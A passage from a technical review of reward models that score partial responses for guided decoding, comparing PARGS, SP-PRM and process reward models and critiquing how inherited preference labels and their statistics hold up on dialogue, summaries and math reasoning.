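| Best-of-N | no | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |
| DPO | yes | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 |
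| PPO | yes | 2.41 ± 0.23 | – |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO (direct preference optimisation) fine-tunes the base model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

On summaries, PARGS scored 0.79 higher than ARGS. Sampling tokens accounts for 0.30 of this, and the new reward model accounts for the rest. A paired test on responses to the same prompts gives a p-value of about 0.000005 for the full difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. PARGS and PPO differ by only 0.05, far less than either standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Matching PPO without fine-tuning would still be a good result.

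GPT-4 also judged the summaries, and preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of comparisons, to DPO in 59%, to PPO in 56% and to best-of-N in 55%. If these judgements covered the same 100 prompts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so only the result against ARGS is clearly above 50%.

The PARGS reward model had an additional pass through the preference data, which complicates the comparison with ARGS because more training might help even without prefixes. A fair control would give a full-sequence model the same additional pass on complete responses.

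The weight β also complicates the comparison. In a separate test with ten candidate tokens, the average reward for PARGS summaries was −0.02 at β = 0.5, 3.35 at 1.0, 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2.0, and 2.65 at 2.5. These differences are much larger than the gap between ARGS and PARGS, so a comparison is only fair if both methods have a well-chosen β. The test also casts some doubt on the absolute figures. Rashid and colleagues list β = 1.5 for the main summary experiment, which also used ten candidates, but its average reward was 2.36. The two results differ by nearly six standard errors, so something else must have changed between the runs. With fifteen candidates, the reward at β = 1.5 fell to 2.07.

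### Results on dialogue and general instructions

In the HH dialogue experiment, most of PARGS's gains are too small to distinguish from chance. PARGS beat unguided sampling with a p-value of 0.01, but the p-value was 0.46 against ARGS and 0.20 against Controlled Decoding, another method that guides an unchanged base model. GPT-4 rated PARGS above ARGS in 49% of cases and below it in 40%, with ties in the rest. It rated Best-of-N above PARGS by 53% to 36%, and DPO above PARGS by 59% to 27%.

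One possible reason is that the beginnings of HH-RLHF responses contain less information about which response is better, as the halfway accuracies suggested, and label inheritance can't add the missing information. The small reward model may also have been too weak for the larger base model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Guidance evidently did not push all of PARGS's responses towards the same wording. Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each dialogue prompt and measured their overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical texts. The overlap was slightly lower for PARGS (0.188) than for unguided sampling (0.195) or DPO (0.207).

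Results on UltraFeedback fell between those on the other two datasets. The reward model for this dataset was built on phi-1.5, a small language model. PARGS beat Controlled Decoding (p = 0.004) and ARGS (p = 0.04). The evidence against ARGS is weak because the paper tests PARGS against five methods on this dataset, and a strict correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. PARGS showed no sign of an advantage over best-of-N (p = 1.0).

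This dataset is also the only one on which people compared the methods' outputs. Six evaluators scored pairs of responses from 1 to 5 for following instructions, correctness and helpfulness, without knowing which method had produced which response. The reported percentages correspond to these counts out of 20:

| PARGS compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 9 | 10 | 1 |
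| Controlled Decoding | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| DPO | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Ignoring ties, if the two methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as nine to one would have a probability of about 2%. The probability would be about 4% for twelve to three and about 45% for ten to six. The evaluators' judgments give some support to the claim that PARGS improves on ARGS, but half of the comparisons between these two methods ended in a tie, and 20 comparisons are too few to estimate the size of the improvement.

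## When the preferred response does not have the better beginning

Label inheritance marks the preferred response's prefix as the better one at every length, although annotators compared only the complete responses. If a prefix's value is the average reward of the base model's completions of it, an inherited label can be misleading for three reasons. The two prefixes may be equally good, the rejected response may happen to have the better prefix, or most responses in the preference data that start with a good prefix may continue it badly.

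### Equally good beginnings

If one response opens with "Sure, you should" and the other with "Certainly, you should", the annotator's reason for choosing between them came later, so the label on these prefixes is effectively random. Identical openings would do no harm, because the model gives them the same score. But when the wording differs, the model can learn to score one opening above the other based on that random label.

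With unlimited data, the coin tosses cancel out and both openings get the same score, but with little data they often don't. If a dataset contains only four such pairs, the split is uneven 62.5% of the time, and a split of three to one corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or 1.1. At β = 1, that gap triples the odds of one word over the other. With 100 pairs, a typical imbalance is 55 to 45, and the gap is only 0.2. Rare words and phrasings therefore get the largest accidental scores. A network that generalises well will reduce this effect, but a decoder that scores ten or more candidates at every position still has many chances to pick a token for a surface feature unrelated to quality.

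Noise of this kind mostly weakens a reward model. Suppose one kind of response truly wins 90% of its comparisons, and 30% of all labels are flipped at random. The observed win rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, so the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7 but keeps its sign. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance to noise in reward models trained on complete responses. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when random noise corrupted a quarter of the training labels, and to 53.2% when all labels were random. For very short prefixes, probably far more than a quarter of the labels are effectively random.

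### A better beginning in the losing response

For the burning-oil question, suppose annotators rightly prefer "Small fires usually go out. If this one doesn't, slide a metal lid over the pan." to "Turn off the heat right away, then pour in a glass of water." After five words, the responses are "Small fires usually go out" and "Turn off the heat right". The first is still labelled as preferred because it inherits the full response's label, even though it is complacent and the second is useful.

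Other comparisons can correct the mistake. If responses that begin by turning off the heat usually win, the trained score will reflect this, and the one bad label will matter little. But if a good beginning loses most of its comparisons, more data of the same kind will reinforce the error.

### The best response can have the lower-scoring prefix

In their FaRMA paper, Rashid and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a dataset of three comparisons between four responses. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but the burning-oil question can illustrate it.

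| Winner | Loser |
|---|---|
| Cover it with a metal lid | Cover it with baking soda |
| Cover it with baking soda | Cover it with a glass of water |
| Cover it with baking soda | Cover it with a paper towel |

The lid response is the best of the four. Cutting every response after four words leaves only two different prefixes, "Cover it with a" and "Cover it with baking". The prefix of the best response wins one comparison and loses two.

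Let d be the score of "Cover it with a", the prefix of the best response, minus the score of "Cover it with baking". The one comparison that "Cover it with a" wins raises d with a gradient of size 1 − σ(d), and each of the two it loses lowers d with a gradient of size σ(d). The gradients cancel when 1 − σ(d) = 2σ(d), so σ(d) = 1/3 and d = −log 2, or about −0.69.

At β = 1, this halves the odds of "a" against "baking". In the earlier decoding example, the base model gave "a" a probability of 30% and "baking" 20%, or odds of three to two. After guidance the odds are three to four, so a decoder that always takes the top token now misses the best answer. Training on a thousand copies of the same three comparisons would give the same result.

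The score also depends on which responses the dataset's designers chose to compare. If annotators had held the same preferences but compared the lid and baking-soda responses three times instead of once, "Cover it with a" would have won three comparisons out of five, and its score would be log 1.5 above the other beginning's.

Whether the original score is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Rashid and colleagues hold that a prefix should be worth as much as its best continuation, and by that standard the score is wrong. If the score is instead meant to estimate what will follow, a low score is fair when the base model also recommends water or paper towels two times out of three after "Cover it with a", because the opening is then risky. The score is wrong by both standards when the base model, alone or with guidance, would nearly always choose the lid.

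The theorem states only that such a case can exist. How often it occurs in real data is an empirical question.

### Tasks in which the beginning usually decides

Inheritance is most plausible when the feature that decides the comparison appears early in a response. A refusal, a rude tone, the wrong language or a misunderstanding of the question usually shows in the first few words. In such comparisons, the preferred response normally has the better beginning.

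*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained on truncated responses with the original preference labels. On UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with both full responses and the first half of each response. It fell to 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. A model trained on responses written by people showed a similar pattern, scoring 70.1% on RewardBench with full responses, 70.6% with the first half and 67.1% with the first quarter.

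Much of the preference signal in these datasets evidently appears early in the response. But cutting each response at a fixed share of its length leaves the longer response with the longer prefix, so a model could gain some of this accuracy just by learning that annotators favour long answers. PARGS removes that cue by cutting both responses at the same token position. Qi and colleagues warn that training on beginnings produces shallow alignment, which improves benchmark scores but may move a model further from what people value.

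A more direct test is to complete the prefixes and compare the results. Xiao, Chen and colleagues did this for 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025). They cut both responses at various lengths, had a language model write several completions from each prefix, and scored the completions with the reward model ArmoRM. On average, completions of the preferred response's prefix scored higher, even when the prefix was short. The gap grew with prefix length and then levelled off.

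The average gap between two prefixes isn't enough to work out how many individual labels are right. If the gap is normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation twice its average, the preferred response has the better prefix in only 69% of pairs. Xiao and colleagues checked individual pairs after cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one. When a model rewrote the missing end, the original ranking survived in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. The lowest rate came from the setting where the model completing the prefixes had not written the original responses. These rates are a rough upper limit for PARGS, whose cuts can come after only a handful of tokens.

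Their method, POET, uses the shortened pairs to fine-tune a language model with DPO or the related algorithm SimPO. It does not train a separate reward model, but it relies on the same assumption about labels. The gains were largest in safety. Training on safety comparisons raised the share of safe responses to 500 harmful instructions from 45.2% to 82.1% for one model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for another. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to how early safe and unsafe responses diverge, since they usually begin with either a refusal or an offer to help.

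They also report that the method needs reliable labels. In three experiments with Llama-3-8B, it lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following, by 2.8 points when 93.8% of the rankings still held after the cut, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points when 98.5% and 98.9% did. In their main results, though, models trained on UltraFeedback gained up to 11.8 points when only 91.4% of rankings held, so having 6% of labels wrong may not be what lowered the win rate. The unsuccessful experiment also used pairs whose two responses were much closer in quality, which could explain the loss equally well.

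### What strict score consistency requires

The most detailed evidence against plain inheritance comes from Xie and colleagues, who developed the method SP-PRM. Formally, their ideal of score consistency requires that, for any two responses y1 and y2 to the same prompt and every length t,

r(y1) ≥ r(y2) implies r(y1_1:t) ≥ r(y2_1:t),

with padding for the shorter response. The lid and water responses showed earlier how this can force two prefixes to tie. In fact it does so whenever the ranges of their possible final scores overlap.

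Two prefixes, p and q, have equal length. Completions of p score between 0 and 4, and completions of q score between 3 and 7. The best completion of each prefix scores higher than the worst completion of the other, so the two prefixes must have equal scores.

Ties are also transitive. If completions of a third prefix s score between 6 and 10, then s must tie with q. Because q ties with p, s must also tie with p, even though every completion of s is better than every completion of p. Almost any prefix can lead to a good response or a terrible one, since a writer can correct a bad start or ruin a good one. Score consistency therefore makes nearly all prefixes of the same length tie when it is applied to all possible responses.

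This weakens the theorem of Xie and colleagues that such a reward model can guide a search to the highest-scoring response, whether token by token or in larger chunks. The proof correctly shows that the next token of the best response never scores below any alternative, but its conclusion that the search will choose this token follows only if there are no ties. When all responses have the same length, a model that gives every unfinished text a score of zero satisfies the definition perfectly but gives the search no guidance.

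This objection doesn't rule out the practical method, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require the definition to hold. The loss fits win rates, as Lemma 2 describes, and these can differ between prefixes whose ranges overlap. After SP-PRM training, the rankings from the paper's reward models still matched the inherited labels on only about 65% of 50-token prefix pairs.

### How often other judgements agree with inherited labels

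Xie and colleagues compared the inherited labels on HH-RLHF with two other rankings of the same prefixes. One came from full-sequence reward models, and the other from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, large language models used in place of human judges.

| Ranking compared with the inherited labels | Agreement at 5 tokens | Agreement at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence reward models | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | under 45% | under 65% |

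The published formula counts agreement only when the judge rates the winner's prefix strictly higher, and the published GPT-4 prompt allows the judge to call two answers the same, so ties count as disagreement. An agreement figure below 50% therefore does not show that the judges usually preferred the loser's beginning, or that reversing every label would be an improvement. It would show both if the judges had to choose one prefix every time.

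If a share s of the pairs are ties and the inherited label is right in a share a of the rest, the agreement rate is (1 − s) × a. A rate of 45% could mean that a tenth of the pairs are ties and the labels are right half the time in the rest, or that a quarter are ties and the labels are right 60% of the time in the rest. It could also mean that there are no ties and the labels are worse than chance. Ties are likely to be common at five tokens, since many replies in a dialogue start with the same words. Xie and colleagues don't report how many there were, so we can't conclude from the 45% figure that short inherited labels are worse than random, though it does suggest that they contain little information.

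Another reason for doubt is that the judge is prompted to choose the better of two possibly incomplete answers, not the one more likely to end well. A polite but empty opening may look better than a blunt one that leads to the right advice. In such a pair, the inherited label could be correct and the judge wrong.

These low rates are consistent with the 91% to 98% measured by Xiao and colleagues, who cut responses near the end and judged the completions, mostly for general instructions. Xie and colleagues cut after a few words of dialogue and judged the fragments. Together, the studies suggest that inherited labels are unreliable in the first few tokens and become dependable later, at a rate that will depend on the task.

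### Removing and weighting prefix pairs

The full-sequence reward models and the language-model judges agreed with each other on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length. At five tokens, both agreed with the inherited labels less often than that. SP-PRM therefore uses a full-sequence model, called the reference model, to check the label of every prefix pair during training.

1. The reference model scores both prefixes.
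2. If it scores the loser's prefix at least as high as the winner's, training ignores the pair.
3. Otherwise, the gap between the two scores becomes a probability p = σ(gap).
4. The entropy H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how uncertain the reference model is.
5. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is multiplied by 1/H.

A gap close to zero gives a weight of 1.4, a gap of 3 gives 5.2 and a gap of 5 gives 25. The weight has no upper limit, so a few pairs with large gaps can dominate training. The weight also jumps at zero, where a tiny change in the reference scores can take a pair from being ignored to having a weight of 1.4. If the reference model agrees with about as many labels as the models in the table do, the filter removes roughly two fifths of the short prefix pairs.

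A reference model always ranks two given prefixes the same way, and the rule deletes every label that contradicts this ranking, so all remaining labels for those two prefixes favor the same one. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. In the three-comparison example, a reference model that ranks "Cover it with a" higher would leave only the comparison won by the lid, and the prefix would win its only remaining comparison. A reference model with the opposite ranking would leave the other two comparisons, and the prefix would lose both. In either case, the win rates in the preference data no longer determine the order of the prefixes.

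SP-PRM thus comes close to copying the reference model's ranking of prefixes. The inherited labels affect only which pairs are used and how often. This is sensible if the reference model ranks prefixes well, but it is itself a full-sequence model, and its standard training loss doesn't constrain its prefix scores. Its agreement with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 is somewhat reassuring, although all three models could share a bias toward polished openings.

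### The HH-RLHF ablation

To test the reference model's contribution, Xie and colleagues also trained a reward model on inherited labels without the filter or the weights. They used each reward model with several search methods and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with unguided responses. The table gives win-tie rates in percent, with the unguided model set at 50. Each cell lists the rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct first, then Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

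| Search method | Full-sequence model | Plain inherited labels | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, greedy | 56.3 / 52.7 | 46.0 / 47.7 | 57.0 / 55.3 |
| Token-level beam search | 61.7 / 59.0 | 56.0 / 57.3 | 62.3 / 61.3 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 68.0 / 66.0 | 64.7 / 62.0 | 74.3 / 70.3 |
| CARDS | 62.3 / 65.7 | 66.7 / 64.3 | 66.3 / 67.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0 / 67.3 | 64.3 / 65.0 | 67.0 / 71.3 |
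| Best-of-64 | 71.7 / 70.3 | 67.0 / 66.0 | 77.7 / 75.0 |

Beam search keeps several drafts and extends the best ones, here by one token or 30 tokens at a time. CARDS generates one segment at a time and accepts or rejects it based on its reward.

Plain inheritance did worse than the full-sequence model in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was CARDS with the 3B model, where plain inheritance gained 4.3 points. The largest loss was for ARGS with the 3B model, which fell from 56.3% to 46.0%, below the unguided model. Xie and colleagues show a scrambled egg recipe from this setting that consists of two-word fragments and repeats "stir" and "serve" three times each. This is only one example, but the decoder seems to have optimized for a surface feature.

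All the rates are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that the test set had 300 prompts. The standard error of a difference between two rates would then be about four points. The ten-point fall for ARGS is therefore unlikely to be chance, but SP-PRM's 0.7-point advantage over the full-sequence model could easily be. Most of the other differences are too small to distinguish from chance individually, and the twelve comparisons aren't independent, because the same reward models appear in all of them.

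Best-of-N scores only finished responses, yet plain inheritance still lowered all four best-of-N rates, by 2.3 to 4.7 points. The additional training may therefore have made the reward model worse at judging complete responses too, in which case wrong prefix labels only partly explain the ARGS result. SP-PRM raised three of the four best-of-N rates. In the one comparison for which the paper names the reference model, it is Gemma-7B, which is larger than the Gemma-2B model being trained. Some of SP-PRM's benefit may therefore be knowledge passed on from a larger model.

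The ablation also removes the filter and the weights together, so it doesn't show which of them helps. The result would be easier to interpret with two more controls, one that discards the same number of pairs at random and one that uses the reference model directly in the search.

### Why PARGS gained from the same labels

PARGS trains on inherited labels without a filter. It clearly beat ARGS on Reddit summaries, but on HH-RLHF dialogue, PARGS with greedy token selection had exactly the same average reward as ARGS. Xie and colleagues found that unfiltered inheritance made results worse, in an ablation published only for HH-RLHF. The two studies therefore disagree only about dialogue, since only the PARGS study tested unfiltered inheritance on summaries.

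The set-ups for dialogue also differ in nearly every respect.

| | PARGS | SP-PRM ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large | Gemma-2B |
| Prefix pairs | 1.5 times the full dataset | 291,371, from a fifth of the training set |
| Candidates per token | 10 | 30 |
| Token selection | sampling and greedy | greedy for ARGS |
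| Main measure | average reward from a separate model | GPT-4 comparison with unguided responses |

The number of candidates is a likely cause. With 30 candidates, the decoder considers tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability, and a reward model that favors some tokens by accident can promote one of them. PARGS itself did worse on summaries with 15 candidates than with 10. Sampling offers some protection because a small error in the scores changes the odds of each token only slightly, whereas under greedy selection the same error can change the chosen token every time.

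The choice of training data could also matter. Xie and colleagues took about five cuts from each pair on average, so if the winner has a misleading opening, several cuts may repeat the same wrong label. Rashid and colleagues spread fewer cuts over more pairs, so a mistake in one pair has less weight. Finally, the instruction-tuned Llama models already write good dialogue, so guidance can improve it less and damage it more.

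Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS again in the FaRMA paper, with different base models (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for summaries and Pythia-2.8B for dialogue) and a reward model as large as the base model. PARGS averaged 1.56 on summaries, compared with 1.46 for ARGS, and 1.63 on HH dialogue, compared with 1.41. The standard errors are between 0.16 and 0.19, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Neither the large gain on summaries in the first paper nor the harm in the SP-PRM ablation recurred. The effect of plain inheritance seems to depend heavily on the rest of the system.

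### Other ways to handle unreliable labels

Research on noisy preferences has mostly dealt with complete responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares several corrections after flipping labels in the training data. With one of them, CCR, the reward model explained 42.4% of the variance in the true ratings on UltraFeedback, up from 39.5%. It is uncertain whether such gains carry over to prefixes, where errors are concentrated at short lengths and can all favour the same wrong beginning, unlike random flips.

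*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a small network to give each pair a weight. One of its inputs is the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, which are computed from the language model's own probabilities. Correct and flipped pairs got clearly different weights when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, but the two distributions of weights became very similar with 40% flipped on HH-RLHF. Short prefixes in the same dataset may well have error rates near 40%, so reweighting could fail on the prefixes with the least reliable labels.

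Two papers on reasoning evaluate partial solutions without using the preference label from the comparison of full responses. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the part of a solution before its first incorrect step, whether or not the final answer is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that its completions reach the correct answer. It treats the true probability as unknown because a limited number of samples can only provide an estimate.

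## Reasoning tasks, where a wrong answer can begin well

Label inheritance is least suited to step-by-step reasoning, because one mistake can make a solution wrong even if it began correctly. A refusal or a rude tone shows early, but a calculation error can't be detected from the lines before it.

Suppose 24 pupils hire a coach for £180 and buy tickets at £7.50 each. The school contributes £120 and the pupils split the rest equally. Two solutions give different answers, and the correct one becomes the winner of the preference pair.

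| Step | Winner | Loser | Inherited label after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tickets cost 24 × £7.50 = £180 | 24 tickets come to £180 | false |
| 2 | With the coach, £360 | Adding the coach gives £360 | false |
| 3 | The school pays £120, leaving £240 | Less £120, that is £240 | false |
| 4 | 240 ÷ 24 = 10 | 240 ÷ 24 = 12 | true |
| 5 | Each pupil pays £10 | Each pupil pays £12 | true |

After each of the first three steps, both prefixes are sound, and a base model should be about equally likely to finish either one correctly. Label inheritance still labels the loser's prefix as worse, so three of the five cuts produce false labels. In general, if the winner is sound throughout and the loser's first error is at step k of n, then k − 1 of the n cuts compare two sound prefixes. PARGS and SP-PRM cut by token, so the share of such cuts also depends on how long the steps are.

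As with other equally good beginnings, the false labels cancel out only with enough data, and a dataset may contain only a few solutions to each problem. The reward model may then learn to prefer one wording over another, such as "Tickets cost" over "24 tickets come to". If one language model wrote most of the wrong solutions, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to that model's style even where its mathematics is right.

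### Where first errors fall

The damage depends on how far solutions get before they go wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* examines 3,000 incorrect solutions that Qwen3-4B-Base wrote during reinforcement learning, using a process reward model to locate the first error in each. In 88% of them, at least one sound step came before the error, and the sound opening made up 34% of the steps on average. At that rate, about a third of step-level cuts would compare two sound beginnings. The true share is probably higher, because the process reward model tends to place errors too early. When its choices were compared with those of OpenAI's o1 on 300 solutions, it chose the same step 60.3% of the time, an earlier one 25.0% and a later one 9.3%.

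*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad-level). Human experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Many errors came early, in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and between the second and sixth on the two harder sets. Flawed solutions averaged 5.3 to 8.9 steps, depending on the set. Early errors leave fewer cuts with false labels, so inheritance can still label many cuts correctly when the winner is sound.

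When a dataset picks winners by their final answers, the winner often contains a wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Some winners will make a mistake before the loser does. If the winner's first error is at step 2 and the loser's is at step 4, the labels after steps 2 and 3 are reversed, because they rank the winner's flawed prefix above the loser's correct one. If errors fall at similar positions in right and wrong solutions, such reversals could affect up to a quarter of Omni-MATH pairs but fewer than 2% of GSM8K pairs.

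The percentages cover only solutions on which the experts agreed. The first three annotators gave the same verdict on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Zheng and colleagues then brought in up to two more annotators, and still discarded about 30% of all solutions.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) provides indirect evidence from training. It fine-tunes Llama-3-8B on mathematical preferences with a method that assigns an implicit reward to every prefix. Late in training, the gap between winner and loser was concentrated in the final part of the sequence. This is consistent with winners and losers having very similar beginnings, but the final answer is also at the end, so the model may only have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

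### SP-PRM on grade-school problems

Xie and colleagues tested SP-PRM on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B as base models. GPT-4 judged the solutions and failed any that contained a wrong step, even if the final answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Search method | 1B, full-sequence model | 1B, SP-PRM | 3B, full-sequence model | 3B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, greedy | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
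| Token-level beam search | 54.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| CARDS | 53.0 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 57.5 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

Without guidance, the base models scored 54.0% and 61.5%. ARGS with a full-sequence model therefore cost the smaller one 8.5 points, and SP-PRM recovered most of the loss without improving on the unguided model. (For the last entry in the table, the paper's text gives 69.5%.)

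On GSM8K, ARGS also lowered the reward it was using to guide decoding. Xie and colleagues report the average reward of the finished responses, scored by the same full-sequence model used in decoding. It fell from −2.45 to −3.82 for the 1B model and from −0.85 to −1.34 for the 3B model, whereas on dialogue and summaries ARGS raised it. Following the prefix scores thus led to mathematics solutions with worse final scores, a mismatch that Theorem 1 permits. In these experiments, the mismatch did more harm in mathematics than in ordinary text.

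With SP-PRM, methods that search in larger units scored higher than ARGS, which searches token by token. Chunk-level beam search beat ARGS by 7 to 8.5 points, and CARDS beat it by 4 to 6. One likely reason is that a chunk or sentence often contains a whole calculation, which can be right or wrong, while a single token seldom does.

SP-PRM beat the full-sequence model in all twelve comparisons, by 2.0 to 10.5 points. The accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had 200 problems. Each difference would then have a standard error of about five points, so most of the individual gains could be due to chance. The largest gain came in best-of-8, which scores only finished solutions and so can't benefit from better prefix scores. SP-PRM's reward model had trained on 217,304 prefix pairs cut from mathematics solutions, so, as with PARGS, the extra training may explain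 part of the gain.

The GSM8K experiment shows that full-sequence scores can mislead a decoder in mathematics. It doesn't measure how much harm the false labels before the first error do, because none of the runs uses plain inherited labels without SP-PRM's filter and weights.

### Human labels up to the first error

The most direct remedy is to ask people which steps are right. Lightman and colleagues did this in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which annotators judged individual steps. At the end of each step, a process reward model trained on such labels outputs a probability p that the step is correct. The loss is −log p if the annotators accepted the step and −log(1 − p) if they rejected it.

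In the school-trip example, the loser's first four labels would be sound, sound, sound and wrong. These labels don't depend on the final answer, so they correct the false comparisons between sound beginnings and also reveal mistakes in winners.

Annotation usually stops at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. For example, "Each pupil pays £12" follows correctly from step 4, but step 4 is wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the same reason for asking only for the earliest error in ProcessBench.

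Their benchmark scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and the share of sound solutions it accepts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 86.1% of sound ones, for an F1 of 44.3. Its average F1 over the four sets was 56.5, although the human labels in PRM800K covered only MATH problems.

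### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaces the annotators with completions generated from the end of each step, and labels the step based on how many of them reach the correct answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried this at scale with eight completions per step. A hard label marks a step as sound if at least one completion succeeds, while a soft label is the fraction that succeed.

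In the school-trip example, rollouts would normally give the loser's first three steps a good label, which fixes the main problem with inheritance. But rollouts introduce new errors for both sound and flawed steps. If completions from a sound step succeed only 20% of the time because the problem is hard, all eight fail with probability 0.8^8, or 17%, in which case the step is labeled "wrong". If the completing model repairs a flawed step one time in ten, at least one of the eight completions succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, in which case the step is labeled "sound".

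*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) illustrates the first kind of error. A solution correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23, but a process reward model trained on rollout labels gave the step a very low score. After repeated retraining with the paper's method, which allows for wrong labels, the model gave the step a high score.

Zhang and colleagues compared rollouts with two other sources of labels, a language-model judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and the human annotations in PRM800K.

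| Labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' own rollout labels gave the best result on GSM8K, where solutions with correct answers seldom contain a wrong step, but did badly on Omni-MATH, where about half do. The model trained on these labels also rejected nearly half of the sound solutions there, as one would expect if many sound steps in hard problems had been labelled wrong because every completion failed. Requiring more of the eight completions to succeed before a step was labelled correct made both ProcessBench and best-of-8 results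 worse.

The label sources rank differently on best-of-8, with the human labels below both the judge and the larger set of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 rewards a correct final answer even if the steps are flawed, so a model that penalises flawed steps loses points. The differences are small, and none of the four models beat a majority vote over the same eight answers (66.2%).

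The disagreement is partly about what a prefix score should measure. Zhang and colleagues hold that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas rollouts estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Choosing between drafts during decoding requires an estimate of that chance, so poor error detection doesn't by itself make rollout scores unsuitable for search. However, the estimate is rough with only eight samples.

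Zhang and colleagues' solution is to keep a sample only when the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and a model trained on them matched the model trained on the judge's labels on ProcessBench. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, built with the same filter on a larger dataset, reached an F1 of 73.5. The judge scored 61.2, so training on the combined labels made the smaller model better at finding errors than the judge. The final model also beat majority voting in best-of-8, with 67.6%.

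A full-sequence reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 38.9 when applied separately to the prefix ending at each step. This was better than the published Math-Shepherd model's 31.5, but the full-sequence model flagged an error in roughly half of the error-free solutions.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a way to learn about steps from final answers alone, based on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. A wrong answer then implies at least one wrong step, whereas label inheritance treats every prefix of the wrong solution as inferior. The paper's principle fits the school-trip example much better, and in the paper's own examples the predicted probability of an error becomes high at the first wrong step. Inferring correct steps from a correct answer is less safe, because many solutions that reach the right answer on hard problems contain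 errors.

Recent results suggest that step labels are still useful. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) evaluates an implicit process reward model, which is trained on outcomes and derives step scores from token probabilities. The model scored only 23.8 on ProcessBench when each step score covered the whole prefix, and 25.4 when it covered only the current step. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new method beat an ordinary process reward model trained in the same set-up by 9.2%. But Zhang and colleagues' model, which had much more step-level supervision, was the strongest overall. A model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

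### Pairs that part at one step

Preference pairs can also avoid false labels if both responses share the same correct beginning. Step-DPO, a 2024 method by Lai and colleagues that *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes, uses this idea. In the school trip example, both responses would start with the loser's first three steps, word for word. One would then continue with "240 ÷ 24 = 10" and the other with "240 ÷ 24 = 12".

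Step-DPO trains the language model itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) writes the loss for this kind of pair as −log σ(A − B), where

A = β · log [π_θ(better step | shared prefix) / π_ref(better step | shared prefix)]

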